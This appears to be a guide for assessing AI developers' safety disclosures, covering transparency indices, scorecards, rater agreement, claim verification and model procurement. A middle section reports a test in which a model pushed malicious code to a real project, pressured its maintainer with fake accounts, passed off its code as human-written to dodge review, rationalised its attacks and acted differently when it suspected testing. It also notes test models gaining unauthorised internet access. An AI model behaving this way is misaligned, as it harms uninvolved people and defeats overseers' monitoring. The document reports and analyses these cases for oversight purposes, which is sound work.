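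The difference in dates explains more, because Wan and the rest of the Stanford team scored Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card xAI published for Grok 4.1 that November. That card concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk, all of which count in the Atlas. Mamirov and colleagues don't list the models behind xAI's 80%, so the assessor can't be sure how much this card contributed.

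Even if the Grok 4.1 card had earned all ten points for risks and mitigations, xAI would have risen to 24, still far below the average of 41. Many of the other indicators cover matters that a card focused on safety is unlikely to include, such as the pay of data workers, the water used in training and the largest government contracts. A developer's score therefore depends on the choice of questions as well as the date.

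The two indices also require different evidence. A company must publish its code and prompts to earn the Transparency Index's point for a reproducible risk evaluation. A card with specific methods and results can be rated "Detailed" in the Atlas without either.

The Atlas's scorers may be too generous as well. When the Stanford team tried an AI agent on the six companies that hadn't submitted reports, it found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove. The Atlas relies on the votes of three language models that all read the same search results, so they could easily make the same mistake. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers. They also describe 23 subsections while their table lists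 36, which makes it hard to tell exactly what the models scored.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index disagrees with the Atlas mainly because it grades a company's safety practices. In its summary, the institute faults xAI for reporting no tests of its models' ability to do AI research and for having no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a release decision. xAI ranked fourth of eight companies in the December 2025 edition, with a score of 1.17. By the following July, when it skipped the institute's survey for the first time, it had fallen to seventh of nine.

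An assessor can reconcile most of these findings. By late 2025, xAI had probably published a reasonable amount about its newest model's safety tests, very little about how it built its models, and few firm commitments about what it would do if a test went badly. The Atlas's 80% score supports only the first of these conclusions, and fairly weakly, because of how it was scored.

A developer's place can depend on which model is scored, even when the questions are the same. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU AI Act calls for. Swiss AI's larger Apertus model came first with 38 points out of 42, and its smaller one got 32. OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, tied for third with 31 points, or 74%. OpenAI's score of 35 on the Transparency Index is for o3, a closed model. The two indices ask different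 questions, but a buyer who saw only one of these results could form a very different view of OpenAI from a buyer who saw only the other.

### How little the indices measure interpretability

None of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators covers interpretability research. The closest ones cover whether the company releases the model's weights, offers specialised access or lets users see the model's reasoning. Anthropic's scores on these would be the same however much research it published on its model's internals.

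The Atlas's scoring framework has no item for interpretability either, although Mamirov and colleagues noticed the gap. Only about 20% of the 100 model cards in their separate survey mentioned the subject, and they count the interpretability studies in Anthropic's card among the most detailed reporting they saw. SaferAI scores only safety frameworks, so published research doesn't raise a company's score unless its framework commits it to using that research.

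The AI Safety Index counts interpretability as one of several topics under technical safety research. Technical safety research is one of four indicators in the existential safety domain, which is one of six domains. If reviewers weighed the four indicators equally, technical safety research would make up about 4% of the overall score (1/4 × 1/6), and interpretability would be only part of that. A company's overall grade therefore provides almost no evidence about its interpretability work, so an assessor interested in interpretability has to score it separately.

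### A scorecard with four criteria

This scorecard covers the four kinds of evidence an assessor will have collected by now. For each criterion, the developer gets the highest score whose description it fully meets.

| Score | Evaluations | Interpretability | Tools and access | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No results found | No research found | No way found for outsiders to test the model | No outside assessment found |
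| 1 | Results with little or no method | Research on another model only | Outsiders can query the model, but its terms don't clearly allow safety testing | Outside testing with no named tester, or no account of the tester's access |
| 2 | At least five of the nine checklist entries adequate for most important tests | Research on the model on sale | Outsiders can run audit tools on the model with the developer's permission | Named tester, with published scope, access and findings |
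| 3 | At least seven entries adequate, including checkpoint, safeguards and threshold | Use in that model's pre-release assessment, with a control or error rate | As for 2, with research credits or specialised access and written protection for good-faith testers | As for 2, using non-public information, with a written right to publish |
| 4 | As for 3, and outsiders can repeat the main tests or have done so | As for 3, with a documented effect on training or release | Outsiders can study the internals of the model on sale and publish freely | An audit at AAL-2 or above that covers the company, with a public report and an independent check of any redactions |

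The scores measure transparency, so a developer that reports an alarming test result in full still gets a 4 for evaluations if outsiders can repeat the test. The assessor should attach the missing-information code and the date to any zero.

Suppose two invented developers, A and B, receive these scores.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 3 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 1 |
| Tools and access | 2 | 2 |
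| External audit | 1 | 3 |
| Total, all criteria equal | 10 | 9 |
| Total, external audit counted twice | 11 | 12 |

A leads by one point if every criterion has equal weight, but B leads by one point if external audit counts double. The companies tie on evaluations and tools, so their ranking depends only on interpretability and external audit. If these have weights i and e, A's lead is 3i − 2e, so B overtakes A when the assessor weights external audit more than one and a half times as heavily as interpretability.

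Reasonable people will disagree about that ratio. A hospital group with no machine-learning staff might trust an outside auditor more than a paper on activations that it can't evaluate, while a researcher looking for a model to study might prefer A. Either can defend their weights if they choose them before seeing the scores, because someone who chooses them afterwards can usually make a preferred supplier win.

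The assessor should therefore publish all four scores, and give a total only alongside its weights. A minimum for each criterion is often more useful than a total, because a total lets a company make up for a serious gap in one area with strength in another, which the buyer may not be able to accept. If the hospital requires at least a 2 on every criterion, it rejects both companies, A for its audit and B for its interpretability work.

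Similar total scores can hide large differences in what developers disclose. OpenAI and DeepSeek score 35 and 32 on the Transparency Index, but they disclose almost opposite things.

| Topic in the 2025 Transparency Index | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information about the model | 0% | 75% |
| Computing used to build it | 0% | 44% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% |
| Mitigations in the model | 80% | 20% |
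| Monitoring after release | 71% | 0% |

A researcher who wants to know how a model works would learn more from DeepSeek's disclosures, while a company worried about how its supplier handles misuse would learn more from OpenAI's. Even xAI and Midjourney, which have the same total score, differ on 12 of the 100 indicators, with each satisfying six that the other doesn't.

### Two scorers and a range

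Two people should score every developer separately before they compare notes. The Stanford team did this for all 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and its scorers agreed on 89.4% of them. This is the highest rate of any edition, but two people who gave out points at random would also agree much of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

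Companies averaged about 31 points before they responded to their draft scores. If the scorers had each awarded points at random to 31% of the indicators, they would have agreed on about 57% (0.31² + 0.69²). Kappa is then roughly (0.894 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572), or 0.75, which is good agreement for judgements of this kind. But the scorers still disagreed 138 times, almost 11 times per company, so Google's two-point lead over Amazon is too small to base a decision on.

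On a scale from 0 to 4, the size of a disagreement also matters. Suppose two people score six developers on the four criteria, which gives 24 pairs of scores. They match on 16, differ by one point on seven and by two points on one. They agree exactly 67% of the time and to within a point 96% of the time, which is a decent start. If most of the differences are on one criterion, its score descriptions are probably ambiguous, and the scorers should rewrite them and score that criterion again. Stelling and colleagues went further and published their reasoning and supporting quotations for every score, so readers can see where they disagree.

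Scorers will still disagree after discussion in some cases because the evidence is unclear, and a range is then more honest than a compromise. For example, A might get 3 to 4 for interpretability and 1 to 2 for external audit, while B gets 2 to 3 for external audit.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Total, all criteria equal | 9 to 11 | 8 to 9 |
| Total, external audit counted twice | 10 to 13 | 10 to 12 |

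The ranges meet at 9 with equal weights and overlap almost completely when the audit is counted twice, so the assessor can't name an overall winner. The assessor can still say that A is stronger on interpretability and B is probably stronger on audits.

Readers can't calculate such a range for the AI Safety Index, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Small changes in its grades can therefore look more important than they are. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C between December 2025 and July 2026, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. One slightly stricter reviewer could account for the whole change. If one of four reviewers in a domain had lowered OpenAI's grade by a full letter, its overall score would have fallen by 0.04 (1/4 × 1/6). The index also gained two indicators and a reviewer between the editions.

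### Companies that do their own paperwork

The seven companies that wrote their own reports for the 2025 Transparency Index scored an average of 54, while the six whose reports the Stanford team wrote scored an average of 25. The index therefore measures a company's willingness to fill in a long form as well as its openness to the public.

Wan gives two explanations for why companies that write their own reports score higher. First, these companies can include unpublished facts, such as an organisation chart. This matters most for the resources used to build a model, where only self-reporting companies earned any points on 59% of the indicators. Second, companies that decline to write a report may be less open in general. To test this, the team looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as released weights or a change log, so a company gains nothing by writing its own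 report. Self-reporting companies still did better, averaging 4.6 points out of six against 3.5 for the rest. Both explanations are probably right, but the test is too small to show how much each contributes.

Companies also gained from contesting their draft scores. They clarified or corrected an average of 19 indicators, and the average score rose by almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. These gains can reflect real new disclosures, since the final reports are public, but a company with policy staff to spare can also gain points that a busier company misses.

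The effect can also favour the lower-ranked company. OpenAI wrote its own report and scored 35, while the Stanford team wrote Anthropic's, which scored 46. Anthropic responded at length to its draft, but if anything, the scores probably understate its lead over OpenAI.

Companies can also avoid a score. The team contacted 23 companies, and ten have no score because they declined or didn't reply. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. xAI and Anthropic didn't submit reports either, but the team scored them anyway because it considered them too important to leave out. A company missing from the ranking therefore isn't necessarily more open than xAI.

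An assessor can limit this distortion by scoring every developer from public documents first, then sending them all the same questions with the same deadline. Any points a developer gains by publishing new answers should go in a separate column, so readers can distinguish what was already public from what was published only because the assessor asked.

A developer may also tailor its disclosures to score well. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that companies could concentrate on the Atlas's heavily weighted safety sections and neglect the rest. Some tailoring is harmless, as when IBM formatted almost all its answers to the Transparency Index like the team's examples, which mostly made them easier to compare. But an assessor should be suspicious if a card covers every item on a popular checklist and almost nothing else.

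### Developers that report bad news

Indices can also give developers lower scores for being candid. Suppose developers C and D run the same 12 safety tests on their models, and each model fails three. C publishes all 12 results, while D publishes only the nine passes and doesn't mention the other tests. A reader who counts published results will see a 75% pass rate for C and 100% for D, although the two models did equally well.

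The assessor can avoid this by scoring disclosure and findings in separate columns. C gets 12 out of 12 for disclosure and D gets nine. C passed nine of the 12 tests, while D passed between nine and 12, because its three missing results could be good or bad. D no longer looks better than C, but its result is less certain. This method works only if the assessor knows that the three missing tests belong on the list, so the list has to come from a standard, a rival's card or an earlier card, and never from D's own report.

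The existing indices differ in how much they expose a company to this problem. The Transparency Index mostly avoids it because a company earns a point for disclosing a result, whatever the result is. Some admissions of ignorance also earn points. For example, a company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can still earn the point if it says so and names the supplier that does know.

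One indicator in the AI Safety Index rewards companies for reporting serious incidents to governments and other companies. Another, in a different domain, assesses their record of incidents and how they responded. A company that reveals a previously unknown incident might therefore gain on the first and lose on the second. Reviewers set their own weights, so the company can't predict the net effect. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, accepts that companies control what they disclose and that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

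SaferAI's method can penalise another kind of candour. A company that expects its plans to change might honestly write that it "may" pause development if a model proves dangerous, and it would score lower than one that promises to pause without meaning it. Stelling and colleagues defend this rule because outsiders can't hold a company to a "may", which seems right for a document meant to bind the company. But they accept that their scores can overrate a developer that makes detailed commitments and doesn't follow through. The assessor should therefore check whether a developer with a high framework score keeps its commitments.

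## Testing whether the published record matches practice

Most index scores are based on what developers write about themselves. The Future of Life Institute admits that its AI Safety Index has to assume company reports are truthful. An assessor comparing only two or three developers can go further by picking the most important statements and looking for outside evidence on each.

### From documents to marked claims

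1. Copy out every statement that affects the decision, with its date and the version of the document. Keep facts ("outside testers had the final model for four weeks") separate from promises ("we will publish a card with every release").
2. Reword each statement so that evidence could prove it false. "We take safety seriously" drops out at this point.
3. Look for traces, meaning evidence from someone with their own access to the facts, or records the developer can't easily change.
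4. Give each claim one of four marks.

| Mark | When to use it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | An independent trace supports the claim | The testing firm confirms that it had the model for four weeks |
| Uncontradicted | Outsiders could have found evidence against the claim, but a search turned up none | A developer claims that its chatbot never shows advertisements, and no user has reported one |
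| Contradicted | A trace conflicts with the claim | A developer promised a card at launch, and an archived page shows that it came three weeks later |
| Uncheckable | Outsiders can't see evidence either way | "Our board discussed the risks at length" |

"Uncontradicted" can mean a lot or almost nothing, depending on how likely a false claim is to be exposed. Suppose the assessor starts out thinking that a claim has probability p of being true, and that a false claim of this kind would come to light with probability d. If a search finds nothing against it, the probability rises to

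p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

If a claim is 80% likely to be true (p) and a search would have a 50% chance of finding contradicting evidence if it were false (d), finding none raises the claim's probability to 89%. With d at 5%, the probability rises only to 81%, so the search has added almost nothing. A search is more likely to expose a false claim about a chatbot's everyday behaviour, which millions of customers can notice, than one about an internal test, which perhaps twenty employees could notice.

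Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic argued it would not have to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page Risk Report were followed. An assessor has to give a conditional claim like this two marks, one for whether the safeguards would be enough and one for whether Anthropic's staff follow them. The public report helps much more with the first than with the second.

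### Where to find traces

| Trace | Useful for checking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside replications | Test results and claims about behaviour | The outsider may have used another version or other settings |
| Incident reports | Claims about containment and monitoring | They omit incidents that nobody noticed |
| Court and regulatory filings | Dates, money and internal decisions | They are slow, and parts are often confidential |
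| Staff testimony | How the company made a decision, and what it left out of a report | Outsiders can rarely verify it |
| Archived page versions | Deadlines and unannounced edits | Archives miss many files |
| Later corrections | The developer's own mistakes | They include only mistakes the developer found and admitted |

Corrections are the quickest to check because the developer has already identified the error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on July 30, 2026, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, but missed a fourth. Anthropic later searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Anthropic thus contradicted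 its own count of three, but readers who saved only the first announcement would still have the wrong number.

Small edits can also matter. For its first 16 days, the executive summary of the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rated the risk from misalignment as "low". Anthropic then changed this to "very low", explaining that the rest of the card already used that wording. The explanation is plausible, and the change log records it, but anyone who quoted the summary before the change quoted a rating that Anthropic didn't intend.

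The AI Incident Database groups press coverage by incident and suggests similar incidents. One entry links to a Washington Post story reporting that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of models had stopped answering the questions in a cybersecurity test and done something else. An assessor could compare that report with anything OpenAI published about its monitoring in the same period.

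Company filings may soon become more useful, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A company that goes public must tell investors about its material risks, and they can sue if it misleads them. If a prospectus describes a danger that the system card understates, the assessor should ask the developer to explain the difference.

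### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked AI agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

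AISI deliberately left the internet connected and the developers' cyber filters off, so customers don't get the model in this form. But Anthropic's June card also included statements about the model's own dispositions, which an assessor can compare with what AISI found.

In the card, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour, and as more aligned than other developers' models. It acknowledged that the model occasionally acted recklessly. It also reported that the model had tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review, which closely resembled what happened in July. The card also had sections on AISI's earlier tests of the model. Even so, AISI wrote in August that it hadn't anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity.

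In the first of two parts of AISI's October study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. Models on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. Just before the attack, the team edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the team also added a section forbidding the attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The 95% interval for that rate is 4% to 30%, and a buyer would want it to be close to zero.

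For the second part, the team built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Seldom wrote that it might be in an alignment test (2% of samples) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Wrote in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated |
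| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Often ran out of room for text, so the rate might otherwise be higher |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Wrote in 24% of samples that its tool results were fabricated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | More aware than Mythos 5 of being in an alignment test |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | As for Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | As for Opus 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Held back mainly because of practical obstacles |

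The assessor can now mark the claims that Anthropic made in June.

| Claim | Trace | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 sometimes acts recklessly to reach a user's goal | The incident and the replays | Corroborated |
| It did about as well as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own tests | AISI ran different tests | Uncontradicted |
| It behaves about as well as Opus 4.8 | 60% against 8% in AISI's scenarios | Contradicted for long cyber tasks |
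| It behaves better than other developers' models | 60% against 0% for GPT-5.5 | Contradicted for long cyber tasks |
| The risk from misalignment is "very low" | A failed attack can't settle the probability of a catastrophe | Uncheckable |

The second and third claims look alike but get different marks. Anthropic's sentence was about its tests and, as far as outsiders know, was accurate. Most readers would take it as a claim about the model, and that claim failed within two months. An assessor should therefore mark both the literal claim and the one a buyer would rely on.

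The 52-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 may overstate the difference in their dispositions. When Opus 4.8 didn't attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, so a more capable Opus 4.8 might have attacked more often. This does little to support the June comparison, because Anthropic was also releasing a more capable model. The card had reported the right kind of misbehaviour but gave readers little idea of how severe it could be.

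Anthropic has since revised its view. In the September card for Fable 5.1, it referred to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Two accounts of the same incident

Anthropic released its own analysis on October 23, the day AISI published its study. The two organisations agree on most of the facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, consistent with AISI's count, and accepts that these actions affected real people and organisations.

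But this agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because AISI and Anthropic worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings as they went. GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, provided more independent evidence when it confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an outside review, and the assessor should leave space in the record for the result.

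According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the main disagreement is over whether newer Claude models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues consider the question open. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, and models that suspected one generally didn't attack. At best, then, the evidence doesn't contradict the claim that newer Claude models are safer in this respect. Anthropic could test the claim by suppressing the newer models' internal representations of being tested, as it did for Mythos Preview, and rerunning AISI's scenarios. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have access to the models' activations.

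Both organisations have something to protect. AISI's own mistakes look smaller if the fault lies in the model, but it still listed them in August. It hadn't reconsidered open internet access as models improved, it had no monitoring built for the exercise, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. These admissions make the rest of its account more believable. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests models, told the magazine that the experiment was reasonable practice and that AISI was right to disclose the incident.

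Unlike AISI, Anthropic knows how it trained the model, but it also sells the model's successors. AISI depends on developers' cooperation, which it can't take for granted. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without sending it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI's figure of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 therefore came too late to inform the release.

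The study also weakens developers' claims that their monitors found nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid reasons favoured continuing the attack, a pattern the team calls "motivated reasoning". Anthropic had already noted that its monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of its own incidents because the model's reasoning made the actions look justified. Assessors should therefore ask whether a developer's monitors rely on the model's own explanation.

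### Late, altered and disputed promises

An assessor can often check a promise by comparing two dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a model card on April 16, 22 days later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Its Seoul pledge set no deadline for each release, so Google can argue that it kept its word. But people who used the model during those 22 days had no model card to read, so the assessor should mark the claim that Google discloses its risk assessments as contradicted for that period, and record the dates with the mark.

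A promise is harder to judge when the company rewrites it before it falls due. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies had weakened pledges in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's original policy committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, but the February 2026 version dropped this commitment. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop while competitors pressed ahead. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

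Kaplan's argument has some merit, since a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But a promise that lapses when rivals misbehave is much less useful to a buyer, because that is when the buyer would need it. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes the same pressure across the industry, where executives fear that restraint means losing the lead.

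A developer that changes a promise openly hasn't broken it, so the assessor should judge each decision against the version in force at the time and note the change separately. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons, and to its rules on redaction and review. Listing these changes is good disclosure, but readers can't tell from the verdict alone whether the risk changed or only the standard did. The assessor should therefore also apply the old threshold to the new result where possible.

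The best-known alleged breach of California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, involves a similar question of wording. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not following its framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as High, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording ambiguous and argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, which it said this model couldn't do.

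The Midas Project says OpenAI contradicted the promise, while OpenAI says the promise depends on a test of long-range autonomy. OpenAI had only indirect measures for that test, so outsiders can't check its reading. The assessor should record both readings and look for any action by California's attorney general, who enforces the law. The accusation alone isn't a finding. But a framework is poorly drafted if its author can settle a dispute by explaining afterwards what it meant, and that in itself is a reason to lower its grade.

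### What insiders can know

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026, calling the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports covered the resignation and included OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

Someone in that job would know what the drafts contained, which results the company left out and who asked for changes. This makes Robinson a much better witness on OpenAI's reports than on, say, the security of its data centres. But a company with a broken culture can still publish accurate documents, so the criticism doesn't contradict any particular system card. The assessor should look for specific claims, such as a result missing from a named report, and mark those.

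People who leave may be unusually frank, or they may have a grievance or a new career to promote, and their motives can be mixed. In February, Axios' *AI+* (2026) covered a run of warnings and departures at AI companies, including an Anthropic researcher who was leaving partly to write poetry. Staff who stay have reasons to withhold criticism, since they may own shares and can lose their jobs for talking.

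On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It also reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

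The assessor should split this story into separate claims. "Many employees" can't be checked without a count. The claim about stronger internal models has some support in Anthropic's case. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that, according to the August Risk Report, staff used the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement, though a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. This supports "stronger", but the assessor would need newer evidence to judge "far more powerful", because Anthropic could have trained another model between August and November.

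Unnamed sources are also easy to count twice. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. The November story is consistent with this, but the same person could have been a source for both, so an assessor shouldn't treat the two stories as independent.

The claim about containment has the best support because OpenAI confirmed part of it. In "Managing frontier AI risk", published in November, OpenAI disclosed that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and had little to gain from inventing such a failure.

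OpenAI makes more flattering claims in the same document: its frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's engineers can check these claims, but customers need someone independent with inside access to do it for them. The auditor that OpenAI has agreed to hire by December 31 could start by timing a halt order.

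| Source | Well placed to know | Interests to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson | How OpenAI wrote and edited its safety reports, up to the resignation | Justifying the decision to leave |
| Unnamed staff in Axios | The models and tests they worked on | Wanting a slowdown, or protecting a job or shares |
| OpenAI's November document | The dates of its pause and the design of its controls | Reassuring regulators, customers and investors |

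None of these sources can rule out a serious problem that nobody at the company has noticed.

### Does disclosure predict performance?

No published study appears to have tested whether AI developers that disclose more have safer models or fewer incidents. An assessor can make a rough start by comparing the two best-known indices. Eight companies have scores on both the 2025 Transparency Index and the July 2026 AI Safety Index, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.79, where 1 would mean that both indices put the companies in the same order. With so few companies, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to almost 1.

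Even that overstates the evidence. The safety index relies heavily on what companies publish, so a secretive company tends to lose points on both indices whatever it does in private. Company scores also don't distinguish between a company's models. Claude models ranged from 0% to 60% in AISI's scenarios, but they all share Anthropic's company score.

Researchers have studied the question for longer in environmental reporting, with conflicting results. Patten (2002), in *The Relation Between Environmental Performance and Environmental Disclosure*, compared 131 American companies and found that those that polluted more for their size disclosed more in their annual reports. Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Environmental Performance and Environmental Disclosure*, studied 191 companies in five polluting industries and found that the cleaner companies disclosed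 more. They scored voluntary disclosures in environmental reports and on websites, giving weight to specific facts a reader could verify.

The studies may conflict because they measured different things. A company under criticism has a strong incentive to write at length about its good intentions, while publishing verifiable figures mainly helps companies whose figures are good. If AI developers behave similarly, the length of a system card predicts little about their practices, and the number of results outsiders can check may predict more.

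Other researchers have asked whether forcing companies to disclose makes them behave better. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance*, examined a British rule that made listed companies publish their greenhouse-gas emissions. The affected companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European ones. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, studied an American rule that put mines' safety records into their owners' financial reports. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% compared with mines whose owners were exempt, even though the records were already public elsewhere.

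These effects are modest but worthwhile, and the mining result suggests that a disclosure's effect depends partly on who reads it. The effects may not carry over to AI. Carbon emissions and mining injuries are much easier to measure than a model's hidden dispositions, and regulators had figures for each company. California will publish only anonymised totals of AI incidents, which researchers can't match to a developer's transparency score. Even if researchers had an incident count for each of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index, the correlation between incidents and transparency scores would have to exceed about 0.55 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

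## Using the assessment to buy a model or plan research

Nobody has shown that developers who disclose more build safer models, so a high transparency score is a poor reason to trust a product with important work. How much weight a buyer should give the public record depends on what happens when the model is wrong, especially whether someone will catch the error before it does harm.

| Stakes | Example | What the public record can decide |
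|---|---|---|
| Low: someone reads every output, and errors are cheap to fix | Drafting marketing text | Nearly everything, with a short trial for the rest |
| Medium: errors can reach customers before staff notice | A chatbot that answers questions about refunds | Which suppliers to shortlist |
| High: an error can injure someone | Hospital triage | Which suppliers to reject |

When the stakes are high, public documents are much better for rejecting a supplier than for approving one. A hospital can reject a supplier that won't name the model in its product, because that requirement is easy to meet. But a supplier with an excellent system card may still sell a model that underestimates chest pain in older women, and few cards would reveal this.

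### A tool for drafting marketing text

Suppose a furniture retailer with four copywriters wants a tool to draft product descriptions. Choosing a bad tool would cost the retailer about $4,000 in fees and rewriting before it switched. If the public documents have a one-in-five chance of being misleading, the expected loss is $800. That justifies a day of testing but not weeks of confidential negotiation.

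The retailer can learn most of what it needs from the price list and the terms of service, including whether the supplier trains models on customers' text. It can skip most of the system card. If it buys from a marketing-software company, it should ask which model the tool uses and who else receives the text.

For the local test, the copywriters give 30 old briefs to two fictional tools, Sedge and Tarn, and edit the drafts without knowing which tool wrote them. Sedge's drafts take nine minutes each to fix and Tarn's take eleven, and the gap is similar for all four copywriters. Four of Sedge's drafts and one of Tarn's contain a made-up product feature. Thirty briefs are too few to rank the tools on this error, but they do show that both tools make it.

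The retailer buys Sedge on a monthly contract and has a copywriter check every material, measurement and safety claim against the product sheet. If it later wants to publish drafts unread, it will need a much larger test for invented features.

### An assistant for hospital triage

The hospital group wants an assistant that reads a patient's symptoms and vital signs and proposes one of five levels of urgency.

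| Source | What the hospital should learn from it |
|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the terms allow clinical use; which model the product runs on; whether the developer meets the hospital's minimum on each criterion of the scorecard |
| The supplier, in confidence | Audit findings, results for the exact version, known failures and past incidents |
| The hospital's own tests | How often the assistant rates urgent patients too low, by age, sex and language; whether it rates the same patient the same way twice |

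Software that sets patients' priority may also count as a medical device. No system card can replace the approval a device needs.

The hospital first tests the assistant on past visits, with extra cases involving emergencies, children and patients who speak little English. If the results are good, it runs a silent trial, in which the assistant rates every new patient but staff don't see the ratings. Afterwards, clinicians who also haven't seen the ratings decide how urgent each case was. Suppose the trial lasts eight weeks and covers 4,000 patients, 400 of whom needed urgent care.

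| Who sets the priority | Urgent patients rated too low | Other patients rated too high |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 24 of 400 (6%) | 360 of 3,600 (10%) |
| Assistant alone | 20 of 400 (5%) | 430 of 3,600 (12%) |
| Whichever rating is more urgent | 8 of 400 (2%) | 610 of 3,600 (17%) |

These numbers don't justify replacing the nurses, because a difference of four patients could easily be chance. Using the more urgent rating looks much better. It would have caught 16 of the 24 patients the nurses underrated, but it would also have moved four or five extra people a day up the queue.

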